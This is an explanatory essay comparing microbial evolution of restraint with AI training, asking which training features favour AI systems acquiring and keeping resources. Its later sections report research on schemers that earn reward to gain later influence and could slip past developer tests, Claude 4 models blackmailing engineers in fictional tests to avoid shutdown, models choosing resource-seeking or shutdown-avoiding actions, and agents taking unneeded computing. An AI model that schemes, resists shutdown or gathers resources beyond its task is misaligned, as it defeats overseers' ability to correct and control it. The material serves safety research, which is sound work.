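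The researchers let the resistant strain evolve in three settings. In two, it lived with both other strains, with migration limited to neighbouring wells in one and allowed between any wells in the other. In the third, it lived alone, with migration limited to neighbouring wells. They then tested the evolved cells against their ancestor. Cells that had lived with the other strains under restricted migration were the weakest competitors, which suggests they had evolved slower growth than the rest. Cells that had lived alone under the same restricted migration did not show this restraint, because there was no other strain to replace a fast grower.

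The cells that had lived alone became strong competitors under the same restricted migration. This is evidence against the explanation that what looks like restraint might arise only because restricted migration can slow the spread of any beneficial mutation. Nahum and colleagues also ran simulations in which they shuffled the wells that contained only resistant cells. The resistant strain then evolved faster growth, because the consequences of growing fast no longer fell mainly on the fast growers and their relatives.

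### Relatedness and group selection

The pairs of consumers can show how often restrained individuals need to meet their own kind. Suppose that a fraction a of consumers have a partner of their own type, because relatives settle near each other, and the rest have partners drawn at random. If the two types are equally common, a restrained consumer leaves on average

3a + 2(1 − a) = 2 + a

offspring, and a rapacious one leaves

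2a + 3(1 − a) = 3 − a.

Restraint spreads if a is greater than one half, whatever the mix of types. A consumer that holds back has 1 fewer offspring and its partner has 2 more, so 2a must exceed 1. This follows Hamilton's rule, which says that selection favours an act that reduces the actor's own offspring if the benefit to others, multiplied by their relatedness to the actor, exceeds the actor's loss. Here a is relatedness, or how much more likely partners are than random members of the population to share the trait.

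Real neighbours also compete with each other for space and food, which can cancel the benefit of helping them. Wild, Gardner and West (2009), in *Adaptation and the evolution of parasite virulence in a connected world*, included this competition in a model of parasites whose hosts live on small patches. A more virulent parasite spreads faster but kills its host sooner. If the parasites mix completely, the virulence that evolves is the one that gives the most new infections per infected host. In one version of the model, an uninfected host dies at rate 1, an infected host dies at rate 1 + z, and its infection spreads at a rate proportional to 5z/(1 + z). The number of new infections from one host is then proportional to

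5z/(1 + z)²,

which is highest at z = 1, where infection doubles the host's death rate.

In the model, lower virulence evolved when fewer parasites dispersed. A parasite whose offspring stay nearby has fewer hosts left for itself and its relatives, while offspring that leave may find patches with fewer parasites. Killing its host can help a parasite's relatives on the patch, because it removes the parasite as a competitor and frees a space where a new host can settle. This favours higher virulence, but it was too weak to outweigh the other effects.

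Some biologists describe these results as group selection, others as kin selection. In the example, a pair of restrained consumers leaves 6 offspring, a mixed pair 5 and a rapacious pair 4, so selection between pairs favours restraint. Selection within mixed pairs favours rapacity. Kin selection, which counts each consumer's effects on itself and its relatives, gives the same prediction. Wild and colleagues stress that the two methods are mathematically equivalent.

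They disagree that restrained viruses are evidence for Wynne-Edwards's view of groups as units of adaptation. They expect a group to evolve traits that serve the whole group only in extreme cases, where its members have no conflicts of interest. The phages in Kerr's wells had such a conflict, because a rapacious mutant could always take over a well of prudent phages.

### Sparing a host and keeping rivals out

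A phage can also benefit from leaving its host alive. Phage lambda can insert its genes into a bacterium's chromosome, and the bacterium then copies them whenever it divides. In *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies*, Berngruber, Lion and Gandon (2015) compared ordinary lambda, which kills about 40% of newly infected cells, with a mutant that kills 96%.

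They placed equal numbers of cells carrying each virus on a film of uninfected bacteria. They left some films undisturbed and mixed others for 30 seconds, for 24 hours, or for 24 hours under a layer of liquid. After a day on the undisturbed films, the mutant's competitive fitness had fallen about 100-fold. On the films mixed under liquid, it had risen about fivefold. The other two treatments gave results in between.

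Part of ordinary lambda's advantage on undisturbed films came from excluding the mutant. A bacterium that carries lambda resists infection by a second phage, and the mutant provides weaker protection. The mutant therefore mostly cannot infect the cells that ordinary lambda infects without killing. Mixing helped the mutant by bringing it into contact with cells that neither virus had infected.

Whether selection favours restraint also depends on the stage of the epidemic. In the model, the virulent type increased early at every level of mixing, because uninfected hosts were still plentiful. Milder viruses gained later, as those hosts ran short. Less mixing made the virulent type's early advantage much smaller.

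### Slow spread without restraint

A virus may spread slowly because it uses its hosts gently, or because it kills them before making many copies, as Leggett, Wild and colleagues (2017) point out in *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*. They worked with a phage that must burst its host, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, to spread. Some strains took about 29 minutes to do this and others about 37. The faster strains competed better when several phages infected the same cell, but transmitted less to new hosts.

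The researchers set up groups of 12 wells, putting either one phage strain in each well or a fast and a slow strain together. They moved the phages to fresh bacteria every 8 or 24 hours, and bacteria were scarcer on the 24-hour schedule. After three transfers, or about 20 phage generations, phages from the 24-hour groups killed bacteria in about 28 minutes, whether or not they had shared their wells with another strain. Phages from the 8-hour groups with one strain per well took about 31 minutes. The high relatedness in single-strain wells therefore favoured slower killing only when bacteria were more plentiful.

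Leggett and colleagues acknowledge that their starting strains constrained this result. Fast killing and low transmission already went together in those strains, so selection for one also favoured the other. Each well also began with a million phages per bacterium, so several often infected the same cell. The experiment shows that fast killing can evolve along with low transmission, but not how often this happens in nature.

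Parasites can also show restraint in spreading between hosts without showing it within each host. Bashey (2007) notes that in Kerr's experiment, and in a similar one by Boots and Mealor on a moth virus, the restrained viruses infected fewer hosts but did not exploit each host more gently. In the later work on T4, however, the rapacious phages both entered and left their hosts quickly. In insect-killing nematodes, Vigneux, Bashey and colleagues found that low migration led to faster exploitation of hosts.

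Slow infection sometimes benefits the individual directly. *Fitness benefits of low infectivity in a spatially structured population of bacteriophages* describes a phage that evolved on agar plates and attached to bacteria more slowly because of a single mutation in its outer shell. The mutant formed larger plaques, the patches that phages clear in a layer of bacteria, and the plaques held more phages per unit area. In the paper's model, phages that attach less readily travel further before they infect a cell. Domingo-Calap, Mora-Quilis and Sanjuán (2020), in *Social Bacteriophages*, argue instead that slower attachment gives the bacteria more time to multiply. Travelling further helps the slow phage itself reach new hosts, but any nearby phage can use the extra bacteria, so under the second explanation the advantage depends on which phages are nearby.

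Bacteria can also evolve to form larger populations without leaving anything for their rivals. In *Increased survival during famine improves fitness of bacteria in a pulsed-resource environment*, Pekkonen, Korhonen and Laakso (2011) gave two species fresh food only once every seven days. Both evolved larger populations and survived food shortages better than their ancestors. Their maximum growth rates stayed the same, except that one species grew faster when it lived with the other and the food supply fluctuated more. Pekkonen and colleagues call the new strategy prudent and found no trade-off between fast growth and surviving famine. Because a cell that survives a famine can use the next delivery of food, this kind of prudence can spread even among unrelated competitors.

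### Growth rate against yield

Many cells can get energy from sugar either quickly or efficiently. In yeast, respiration produces about 18 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, from each molecule of glucose. Fermentation produces only 2, yet yeast and many bacteria ferment when sugar is abundant, some even with enough oxygen to respire. Bachmann, Bruggeman and colleagues (2016), in *Public goods and metabolic strategies*, review evidence that *E. coli* needs more protein to get its energy by respiration than by fermentation. A cell with plenty of sugar can ferment and use the protein it saves to grow faster.

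Efficiency is a form of restraint when it requires a cell to take up sugar more slowly than its rivals. *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways* (Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer, 2001) argued from models and biochemical evidence that slow, high-yield energy production is a cooperative use of resources, and concluded that it may evolve in spatially structured populations.

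An example with invented numbers shows why. A fast cell doubles every hour and needs 2 units of sugar for each new cell. A slow cell doubles every 90 minutes and needs 1 unit. If one cell of each type shares 200 units, the fast type has about 91 cells when the sugar runs out, and the slow type has about 20. If each cell instead has its own droplet with 100 units, the fast type ends with 51 cells and the slow type with 101. The slow type does better in droplets because it uses sugar more efficiently and the fast type can't reach the sugar it hasn't used yet.

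In *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies*, Bachmann, Fischlechner and colleagues (2013) applied this kind of selection to *Lactococcus lactis*. They suspended droplets of growth medium in oil, let single cells found separate populations, then mixed the populations and distributed their cells among new droplets. Over repeated rounds, strains evolved that produced more cell material from the same food. Their mutations altered glucose transport into the cell and shifted its metabolism towards a more efficient kind of fermentation. Strains with higher yields grew more slowly.

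Droplets can select for smaller cells as well as efficient metabolism, because a variant that makes smaller cells can produce more of them from the same food, as the 2016 review points out. The review also cautions that some apparent trade-offs may be correlations that selection could break. Frank (2022), in *Microbial Life History*, explains why a failure to find a trade-off is equally hard to interpret. If microbes grown without competitors stop making toxins, for example, the resources they save could increase both their growth rate and their yield. He recommends testing whether growth rate changes in the predicted direction when conditions change, such as whether it rises as the competitors in a population become more genetically mixed.

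The timing of each round also affects which type wins. In the example, the fast cells exhaust their droplets in less than six hours, and the slow ones need about ten. If the experimenter mixes the droplets after six hours, the fast type has 51 cells per droplet and the slow type only 16. The slow type overtakes the fast type after about eight and a half hours. Restraint can spread only if the food that a restrained consumer leaves stays within reach of that consumer or its relatives, and they have time to use it.

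## Is AI training selection in the biologist's sense?

In the droplet example, whether the fast or the slow cells won depended on when the experimenter mixed the droplets. AI developers also decide what to score and when, but an ordinary training run has no breeding population. Most of the run changes a single network in small steps. Lewontin's conditions (variation, unequal reproduction and inheritance) still apply to parts of the process if we treat tendencies inside the network as the things that vary and spread.

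### Three stages of training

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, begin with pretraining. The network processes a huge collection of documents and, at each point in the text, assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word more probable. Each step starts with the parameters from the previous step, so inheritance is almost perfect. But no individuals compete, and the consequences of behaviour don't affect the adjustments. Training strengthens a pattern that predicts what a miser in a novel will do next, whether or not the miser ends up rich.

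Something like competition does occur inside the network. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained networks to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 9 + 5 makes 2. The networks started with many circular representations of the numbers, but only a few lasted to the end of training. Those with strong signals and gradients at the start were most likely to survive. Equations inspired by ecologists' models of interacting species described the competition well. The representations compete for scarce resources within the network, so the result has no bearing on whether the trained system gathers resources outside it.

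Reinforcement learning usually comes later and fits Lewontin's conditions better. A system's attempts at a task differ because it picks each word at random, according to probabilities it has computed. Training then adjusts the parameters that produce later attempts, making high-scoring choices more likely, so tendencies that score well spread through the system's behaviour.

Reinforcement learning can't directly reward an attempt that never occurs. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports that some researchers conclude from this that the method only brings out abilities that pretraining has already supplied. The paper argues that it can also create abilities, by improving simple steps until the system can combine them. A system that gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on simpler tasks raises its success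 on each step to 95%, it completes the task about 60% of the time. An elaborate strategy for acquiring resources could emerge in the same way, provided that training rewarded the steps.

Finally, developers choose among finished models. At this stage the variants are whole networks, copying preserves every parameter, and the chosen version may run in thousands of copies while the others go unused. This is the stage most like animal breeding. Developers can compare only a limited number of versions, but they can select for traits that the reward didn't measure.

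### One network instead of a population

The essay *Models don't get reward* compares reinforcement learning to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding those that do and killing the rest. After enough generations, the dogs sit on command, although no dog was ever given a biscuit as a reward. The comparison corrects the common misunderstanding that a network receives reward the way a dog receives food.

The comparison with breeding is less accurate about how the change happens. A breeder doesn't need to know what in a dog's brain makes it sit, whereas a training algorithm estimates, for each parameter, whether a small increase would make high-scoring behaviour more or less likely, and then adjusts all the parameters at once.

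*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) shows that one formula covers both natural selection and AI training. In a population, selection changes the average of a trait by the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of relative fitness against the trait. Suppose half the population has a trait value of 1 and half has 3, with relative fitnesses of 0.8 and 1.2, and offspring inherit the trait exactly. The variance is 1 and the slope is 0.2, so the average rises from 2 to 2.2. If every individual had a value of 2, the variance would be zero and selection could not change the average. Training can change a network's parameter without a population of variants, because the algorithm calculates the slope of performance at the parameter's current value and multiplies it by a step size. If the parameter is at 2, the slope is 0.2 and the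 step size is 1, the parameter also moves to 2.2.

Frank's formula also covers Bayesian updating and several standard optimization methods. He presents it as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so it can't predict whether training will produce resource accumulation. That depends on what the score measures and what the network can do to raise it.

The probabilities of different behaviours can also change as the frequencies of organisms do. Let wᵢ be the probability that a system shows tendency i, rᵢ the average reward for that tendency, and R the average reward overall. The replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types, is

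dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R).

Under the replicator equation, a tendency grows if it does better than average. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes this equation as the limit of certain learning rules when their steps become very small. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connects it to the natural policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts each step for how strongly it changes the system's probabilities.

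Plain gradient training treats rare behaviour differently. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a system that mixes fixed tendencies, where training adjusts a number ηᵢ for each and wᵢ is proportional to e^(ηᵢ). The slope of average reward with respect to ηᵢ is wᵢ(rᵢ − R), so the number for a rare tendency hardly moves, however well the tendency scores. With two tendencies that earn 1 and 0, the probability w of the better one changes at the rate

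w(1 − w) under the replicator equation, and

2w²(1 − w)² under the plain gradient.

If the better tendency starts at 1%, it reaches 50% after 4.6 units of time under the replicator equation and after 54 under the plain gradient. If it starts at 0.1%, the times are 6.9 and 506. The units depend on the step size, so the meaningful comparison is within each rule. Starting ten times rarer makes the wait about 1.5 times as long under the replicator equation and more than nine times as long under the plain gradient.

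Barzdukas and colleagues prove that inferior tendencies still eventually fade. But if two tendencies are equally good, the more common one keeps becoming more common, whereas equally fit types in a large population would stay in the same proportions. In this simple model, the habits a network has when reinforcement learning begins have a lasting advantage.

### Behaviour that spreads without reward

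Barzdukas and colleagues also built a mixture of this kind in a small language model. They taught it to answer multiple-choice questions under two names. As "Alice" it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and as "Bob" it did the reverse. The questions differed only in their labels. Afterwards, the model used each name about half the time.

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to the A questions only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. They found the same pattern in three other models.

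Training did not reward refusing B questions. The refusals spread because they belonged to the same pattern as answering A questions, just as the crowded flies' need for more food may have come with faster feeding. Biologists would call the refusals a correlated response. The researchers had built in the connection between the two behaviors, so the experiment shows that training can spread an unrewarded disposition, but not how often this happens.

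### The behavioural selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris gave a general account of this kind of selection in their December 2025 essay, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. In their model, the things that spread are cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the system that affect its actions. For example, one pattern might make a robot reach for rubbish when rubbish is in view. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to what the system does, which researchers could in principle estimate by disabling the pattern and measuring how much the probabilities of different actions change. According to the model, a pattern gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that leads to its own selection.

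A causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, helps to judge how fit a pattern is. One follows the arrows from the actions the pattern would choose to its influence in deployment, when people put the system to use. In the essay's coding example, arrows run from the system's actions through the test results and the second AI model's grade to the reward. The reward increases the pattern's influence in deployment. That influence may in turn lead to later results, such as long-term power or, in a stock example, a vast number of paperclips.

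A motivation can be fit even if what it aims at doesn't cause selection. Suppose a system seeks a high reward figure in the log files. If the best way to get one is to pass the tests, the motivation gains influence, because passing the tests also raises the reward that training uses. If the system instead edits the log without changing that reward, the motivation gains no influence.

Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motivation that are as fit as possible in this graph:

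- A fitness-seeker aims at being selected, or at a close cause of selection such as reward.
- A schemer aims at something that comes after selection. If it wants paperclips in the long run, it earns reward now so as to have influence later.
- An optimal kludge is a patchwork of narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader, which together produce the highest reward. Some may operate only in certain situations, and some may be simple habits.

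Resource-seeking can appear at two places in the graph. If gathering files or computing time helps a system pass tests, the habit comes before the reward and can spread as part of a kludge. If resources are useful for what the system will do after deployment, a schemer tries to be selected so that it can get them. Training strengthens the gathering habit only in tasks where gathering helps, but it can favour a schemer even in tasks that offer nothing to gather.

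All three kinds can behave identically in training, because each does whatever earns the most reward, but they may differ once deployed. For example, each might find computing credit that its task doesn't require. A reward-seeker that allows that it may still be in training might leave the credit alone if it expected a penalty for taking it. A schemer might take it if it expected nobody to notice. A kludge might take it out of a habit of gathering whatever is available, or do nothing because no habit applies.

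*Models don't get reward* discusses an experiment with the video game CoinRun, in which the coin lay at the right-hand end of every training level. When researchers moved the coin to the left, the trained system still went right. A tendency to reach the coin and a tendency to move right would have earned the same scores in training. Similarly, a system may have a disposition to hoard resources even if it never hoarded them in training.

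### What fitness leaves undecided

Several motivations can be equally fit, and training usually stops long before it has eliminated the less fit ones. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore combine fitness with "implicit priors", which cover everything else that makes a motivation more or less likely. They compare combining the two to Bayesian inference. Suppose pretraining makes one motivation 1,000 times as likely as a second, and reinforcement learning then favours the second by a factor of 50. The first is still 20 times as likely as the second.

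Other priors favour different dispositions. A single general aim may take fewer parameters to represent than many separate habits, so a prior for simplicity would favour fitness-seekers and schemers. A prior for speed would favour habits, because the system can act on them without working out how an action serves a distant goal.

When developers choose among finished models, they change which motivations are fit. They can run a test that honestly offers high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker takes the offer, and the developers can then retrain it or decline to release it. A schemer has reason to refuse, because it needs to be deployed. Such tests could weed out reward-seekers and leave schemers, unless developers can detect the schemers in other ways.

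The basic graph omits the order of events in training, which can also matter. If early penalties stop a system from trying a certain trick, it may never discover a subtler version that would earn more reward. A comment on *Models don't get reward* adds that training is less likely to find a strategy that works well when perfected but scores terribly when done slightly worse. There was a similar obstacle to storage in Kooi and Troost's model, where small stores brought no net benefit.

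Mallen has since named reflection as the most important omission. A system that deliberates about its own motivations might change them in ways that training did not reward, and Mallen thinks this could be the main influence on them. Much of human motivation comes from culture rather than directly from selection on our ancestors' behaviour. AI systems might develop something comparable once they can share memories and remain coherent over long periods. If so, the causal graph would describe a system's initial motivations better than its final ones.

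### Five questions, four regimes

The five questions about resources have different answers in nature, in the laboratory, in training and in the market.

| Question | Wild population | Laboratory population | Reinforcement-learning run | Market of deployed systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is scored? | Survival and reproduction, with no one choosing the test | Survival and reproduction under conditions the experimenter sets | Whatever the designers' reward measures | Usefulness to buyers, cost, and developers' decisions |
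| Over what period? | Many generations, with no fixed end | The experimenter's cycle, over repeated generations | Usually one episode | As long as people keep using or copying a system |
| What carries over? | Genes, and sometimes reserves, hoards or territory | Genes, and any stores the experimenter leaves in place | Changes to parameters, but usually nothing the system gathered | Parameters, and possibly memory, money or access |
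| Are shocks shared? | Often for weather, less often for accidents | The experimenter decides | A faulty score can affect many attempts, while chance differs between them | An outage or new law can affect every copy |
| Who else draws on the resource? | Relatives, rivals and other species | Whoever shares the container | Often nobody, unless several systems train together | Copies, rival systems and people |

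Market selection needs separate treatment because deployed systems can compete and multiply in ways that systems in training can't. The biggest difference between a training run and natural selection is that gathered resources usually don't carry over. Most reinforcement learning resets the environment after each episode, so a system that gathered money or files in one episode starts the next without them. The system can still learn to gather resources that it uses within an episode, and some training setups preserve more between episodes than others.

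The trained system also doesn't die or breed. An animal that starves leaves no further offspring, but a system that fails an episode makes another attempt with slightly different parameters. It has no body to maintain between attempts, so it doesn't need a reserve to reach the next one. A losing tendency doesn't have to go extinct either. In the mixture model, its probability approaches zero without reaching it, and a change in the score could in principle raise it again.

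Designers also choose how a system is scored, just as the scientists who starved flies chose the conditions the flies faced. They can go further than those scientists by penalizing a system for using more computing time than a task needs, or by giving no credit beyond a certain amount. This could produce restraint without the limited movement that prudent phages required. But if a system can score higher by disobeying its instructions, training favours disobedience, even if the designers didn't intend it.

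### A starting point in human text

Humans descend from ancestors who competed for food. Machines have no such history, but a language model begins by imitating text that people wrote. That text describes greed, thrift and generosity, and during pretraining the model can learn any of these as patterns of behaviour without being rewarded for what the behaviour achieves.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. As an example, they describe giving Claude Opus 4, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, the start of a reply that mentioned hiding a secret goal. The model continued the reply by saying the goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that training had encouraged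 this goal, which is common in stories about AI takeover.

A controlled experiment supports the idea that training text matters. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models from scratch on collections of text that differed only in their material about AI. They asked the models thousands of questions, each with two possible actions. The undesirable action would serve many goals, for example by acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary text chose it 45% of the time. The rate was 31% when most discussion of AI was removed, 51% when documents about badly behaved AI systems were added, and 9% when documents about well-behaved ones were added.

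The added documents described situations similar to those in the questions. On a separate set of questions without matching documents, the good examples still lowered the rate of undesirable choices from 40% to 6%, but the bad examples made no difference. After all the models received the same further training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the undesirable action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, so early text doesn't determine the outcome in any simple way. The questions also mix resource acquisition with deception and other misbehaviour. And because the experiment varied only text about AI, it doesn't show how much a model learns from descriptions of acquisitive people.

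Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to prevent a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat. In unfamiliar situations where the model could act by using software tools, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI.

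Kutasov and colleagues reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AI systems. The success of a text-based remedy doesn't prove that text caused the blackmail. But they also found that behaviour continued to improve during reinforcement learning, which is hard to explain if the rewards were the cause.

Heavier training could weaken the influence of human text. Marks and colleagues expect that a massive increase in later training would give systems more opportunity to learn goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from any character in the text. They saw no clear sign of this in 2025, although developers substantially expanded such training that year. Networks have also learned chess and Go from random starting parameters without human examples, so any disposition to gain or keep material in those games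 must have come from the training regime.

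## Which training features would favour acquiring and keeping resources?

Five features of training can make resources worth gathering, much as keeping pieces raises a chess program's score. A small invented task shows how each feature works. Trained systems have seized objects, asked for more resources and mined cryptocurrency without being told to, but not all of these cases show that training favoured accumulation.

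### A task with two choices

An agent has a capacity, which could stand for computing power, money or tools. The capacity starts at 1. At each step the agent either collects a reward equal to its capacity or invests, which earns no reward and adds 1 to its capacity. The episode lasts 11 steps, and the score is the total reward.

An agent that always collects earns 11. One that invests k times and then collects for the rest of the episode earns

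(1 + k)(11 − k).

The total rises to 20 with one investment, 27 with two, 32 with three, 35 with four and 36 with five, then falls to 35 with six. The best plan therefore earns nothing for the first five steps and then collects 6 on each of the last six.

The agent can decide one step at a time. Investing gives up a reward equal to its present capacity and adds 1 to every later reward, so the agent should invest as long as the number of steps after the current one is greater than its capacity. At the first step, its capacity is 1 and ten steps follow, so it should invest. After five investments, its capacity is 6 and five steps follow the next one, so it should start collecting.

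Capacity itself doesn't count toward the score, but for five steps an agent following the best plan behaves exactly like one that seeks only capacity.

Gradual training could find this plan. An untrained agent that chooses at random averages 19.25, which is more than it would earn by always collecting, and each investment up to the fifth increases the total.

Each investment here adds a fixed amount to capacity. If each one doubled capacity instead, as reinvested money sometimes does, the best plan would be to invest for nine or ten of the 11 steps, either of which would earn 1,024.

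### How far ahead the score reaches

Some training setups have no fixed end and count later rewards for less. With a discount factor b, a reward n steps away counts for bⁿ of its full value. Collecting forever from a capacity of c is then worth

c + bc + b²c + … = c/(1 − b).

Investing once and then collecting forever is worth b(c + 1)/(1 − b), because every reward is one unit larger but arrives one step later. Investing is better if b(c + 1) is greater than c, which means

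c < b/(1 − b).

The agent should invest until its capacity reaches 9 if b is 0.9, or 99 if b is 0.99. If b is 0.5, the limit is 1, so the agent gains nothing by investing. Raising b from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the best capacity 11 times as large, though a designer may consider the change minor.

The discount factor can also represent the chance that the episode continues after each step. At 0.99, an episode lasts 100 steps on average, and the best plan invests for the first 98. About 63% of episodes end before the agent has collected anything, so someone watching one of them would see only accumulation. The plan still scores about 3,700 on average, compared with 100 for an agent that always collects.

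### Changing one rule at a time

If the 11-step task resets the capacity to 1 after every step, an investment disappears before the agent can use it, so the agent should always collect. Less frequent resets can make investing worthwhile. If the reset comes after every third step, investing once and then collecting twice earns 4, while collecting three times earns 3.

Scoring each step separately has the same effect as resetting the capacity. If the capacity lasts but training credits each choice only with the reward from that step, investing always scores zero. Selection therefore favours investing only if the resource lasts and the score covers a long enough period to include its benefits. These two conditions can arise at different stages of development. If designers train a system on one-day tasks but choose between finished versions by what they earn in a month, the second stage can favour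 investments that the first did not.

A penalty on capacity reduces investment gradually. If the penalty is 4 points per investment, the score after k investments is (1 + k)(11 − k) − 4k, which is highest at three investments. A 9-point penalty exactly cancels the gain from the first investment.

A cap on the total reward, by contrast, removes the reason to accumulate without giving any reason not to. If nothing beyond 10 counts, an agent that always collects reaches the cap with one step to spare. Agents that invest once or five times also reach it, and even one that invests ten times can reach it by collecting on the last step. A system that already had the habit of accumulating would therefore lose nothing by keeping it. Even the smallest penalty on capacity would make always collecting the best strategy. A bonus for finishing early would again favour investing, because an agent that invests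 once can reach 10 in six steps instead of ten.

The effect of a cap also depends on what it applies to. A limit of 10 on the reward from each step would not affect the 11-step plan, which never collects more than 6 in one step. With no fixed end and b at 0.99, the same limit would stop investment at a capacity of 10 instead of 99.

Finally, suppose a rival may take the agent's entire capacity after any step, leaving it unable to earn anything more. The agent should invest four times if the chance of this is 10% a step, twice if it is 30%, and not at all if it is 50%. The risk of theft works like a discount because it makes later rewards less likely to arrive.

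The rival also gives the agent a reason to acquire protection. Suppose the agent can use its first step to acquire a lock that protects everything it owns for the rest of the episode. Even with a 30% risk of theft, it can then earn 30, compared with 4.7 without the lock.

| Change to the 11-step task | Best number of investments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 36 |
| Capacity resets after every step | 0 | 11 |
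| Each investment costs 4 | 3 | 20 |
| Total reward capped at 10 | Any number up to 10 | 10 |
| 10% risk of losing everything after each step | 4 | 17.1 |
| 30% risk of losing everything after each step | 2 | 4.7 |
| 30% risk, but the first step buys a lock | 4 or 5 | 30 |

### Five features to look for

The task gives a list of training features that favour accumulation:

- Carry-over: what the agent gathers is still there when it can use it.
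- A long horizon: the score includes rewards that come well after the gathering.
- Uncapped reward: more capacity continues to produce a higher score.
- Free resources: the score does not charge the agent for what it takes or holds.
- Secure possession: rivals, designers and accidents rarely remove what the agent has gathered.

Removing one feature can outweigh the effects of all the others, just as a single low term could make an animal's store worthless. For example, the reset after every step stopped investment even though capacity was free, safe and unlimited.

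A single training system can allow carry-over between tasks in one place and prevent it in another. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an AI agent called ROME, describes software that can reset a training environment to its original state or save it for later use. The program through which the agent works also keeps a to-do file between sessions. Files and notes could therefore outlast a task if the designers chose to keep them.

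Resources are effectively free to an agent whenever its score doesn't include their cost, even if someone else pays for them. An agent that rents 100 computers to finish a job slightly sooner may cost its developer a lot of money and still receive a higher reward.

### Three kinds of acquisition

An agent may gather resources because that is its task, as when a trading program is scored on the money it makes. It may gather them because they help with some other task, and stop when they no longer help. Or it may be disposed to keep accumulating them even when doing so no longer brings any benefit. This last disposition would be the hardest to control, because the agent would continue accumulating after the incentive was removed.

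The investment task can separate the second kind from the third. Suppose two agents are trained only on 11-step episodes. One compares its capacity with the number of steps left, and the other always invests on the first five steps. Both earn 36, so training would not favour either. In a three-step episode, the first agent invests once and earns 4, while the second agent invests on every step and earns nothing. In an 11-step episode with a reset after every step, the first agent earns 11 and the second earns 6.

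The test is fair only if the agent knows about the new rule. Otherwise it may keep investing out of ignorance. To show that training produced the habit, a researcher would also have to test the system before training, and preferably another copy trained on a version of the task in which investing never helped.

Varied training can discourage such a habit, though perhaps only weakly. If half of the training episodes have 11 steps and half have three, the agent with the fixed habit earns an average reward of 18 and the flexible one earns 20. The difference is small because short episodes offer little reward. If designers instead scored each episode as a percentage of the best possible result, the fixed habit would average 50% and the flexible one 100%.

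Some simulations that seem to show greedy AI systems belong to the first kind. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed 25 language-model agents in a community with three factories. Each agent needed about one unit of resources a day, and the simulation removed any agent that ran out. The factories could produce only 25 units a day at full efficiency. The agents could look for better workplaces, give resources away or attack each other, and some became deceptive or sought power. When the agents were prompted to value power, the population stayed low. But the agents had to gather resources to stay in the simulation, and they received no training there, so the results are weak evidence about which dispositions training produces.

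### Boxes, ramps and locks

In an early example of the second kind, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, hiders gained 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. Seekers received the opposite. Neither team earned points for touching objects.

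After about 25 million episodes, hiders learned to push boxes together and lock them in place as a shelter. Seekers then learned to climb in with ramps, and hiders responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. Much later, seekers learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

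The game's rules had most of the features that favour accumulation. Each episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody earned reward, so the hiders lost no reward by spending that time on boxes. Objects the hiders locked stayed locked until the episode ended or their own team unlocked them. Locking the spare boxes and ramps also kept the seekers from using them, so it was worth taking more objects than the shelter needed.

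Favourable rules did not guarantee that training would find the strategy. Each update to the agents used a large batch of experience, and when Baker and colleagues cut the batch to a quarter or an eighth of its usual size, the hiders never learned to lock away the ramps.

The hiders' behaviour helped them do their task. Baker and colleagues later trained the agents on other tests, including memory and construction, and found modest benefits from the earlier training. Those tests measured how well the agents learned new tasks. To test for a lasting disposition to seize objects, researchers would have to put trained hiders in a space without seekers, reward them for something else, and see whether they still locked up the boxes.

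### Asking for more

Selection can also spread a resource-seeking habit even when the habit itself earns no reward. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) planted nine habits, one at a time, in a small language model. One was to ask the user for more information, data or resources. They trained the model to respond to certain requests with either a good answer that showed the habit or a bad answer that did not.

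Another AI model, GPT-4.1, then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by how helpful and harmless they were, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst. Only the better answer included a request for resources in 43% of pairs, while only the worse one did in 1.5%. The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, a network that predicts which answer a judge would prefer, and then used it to pick the best of up to 16 new answers. The more answers there were to pick from, the more often the selected answer included a request for resources.

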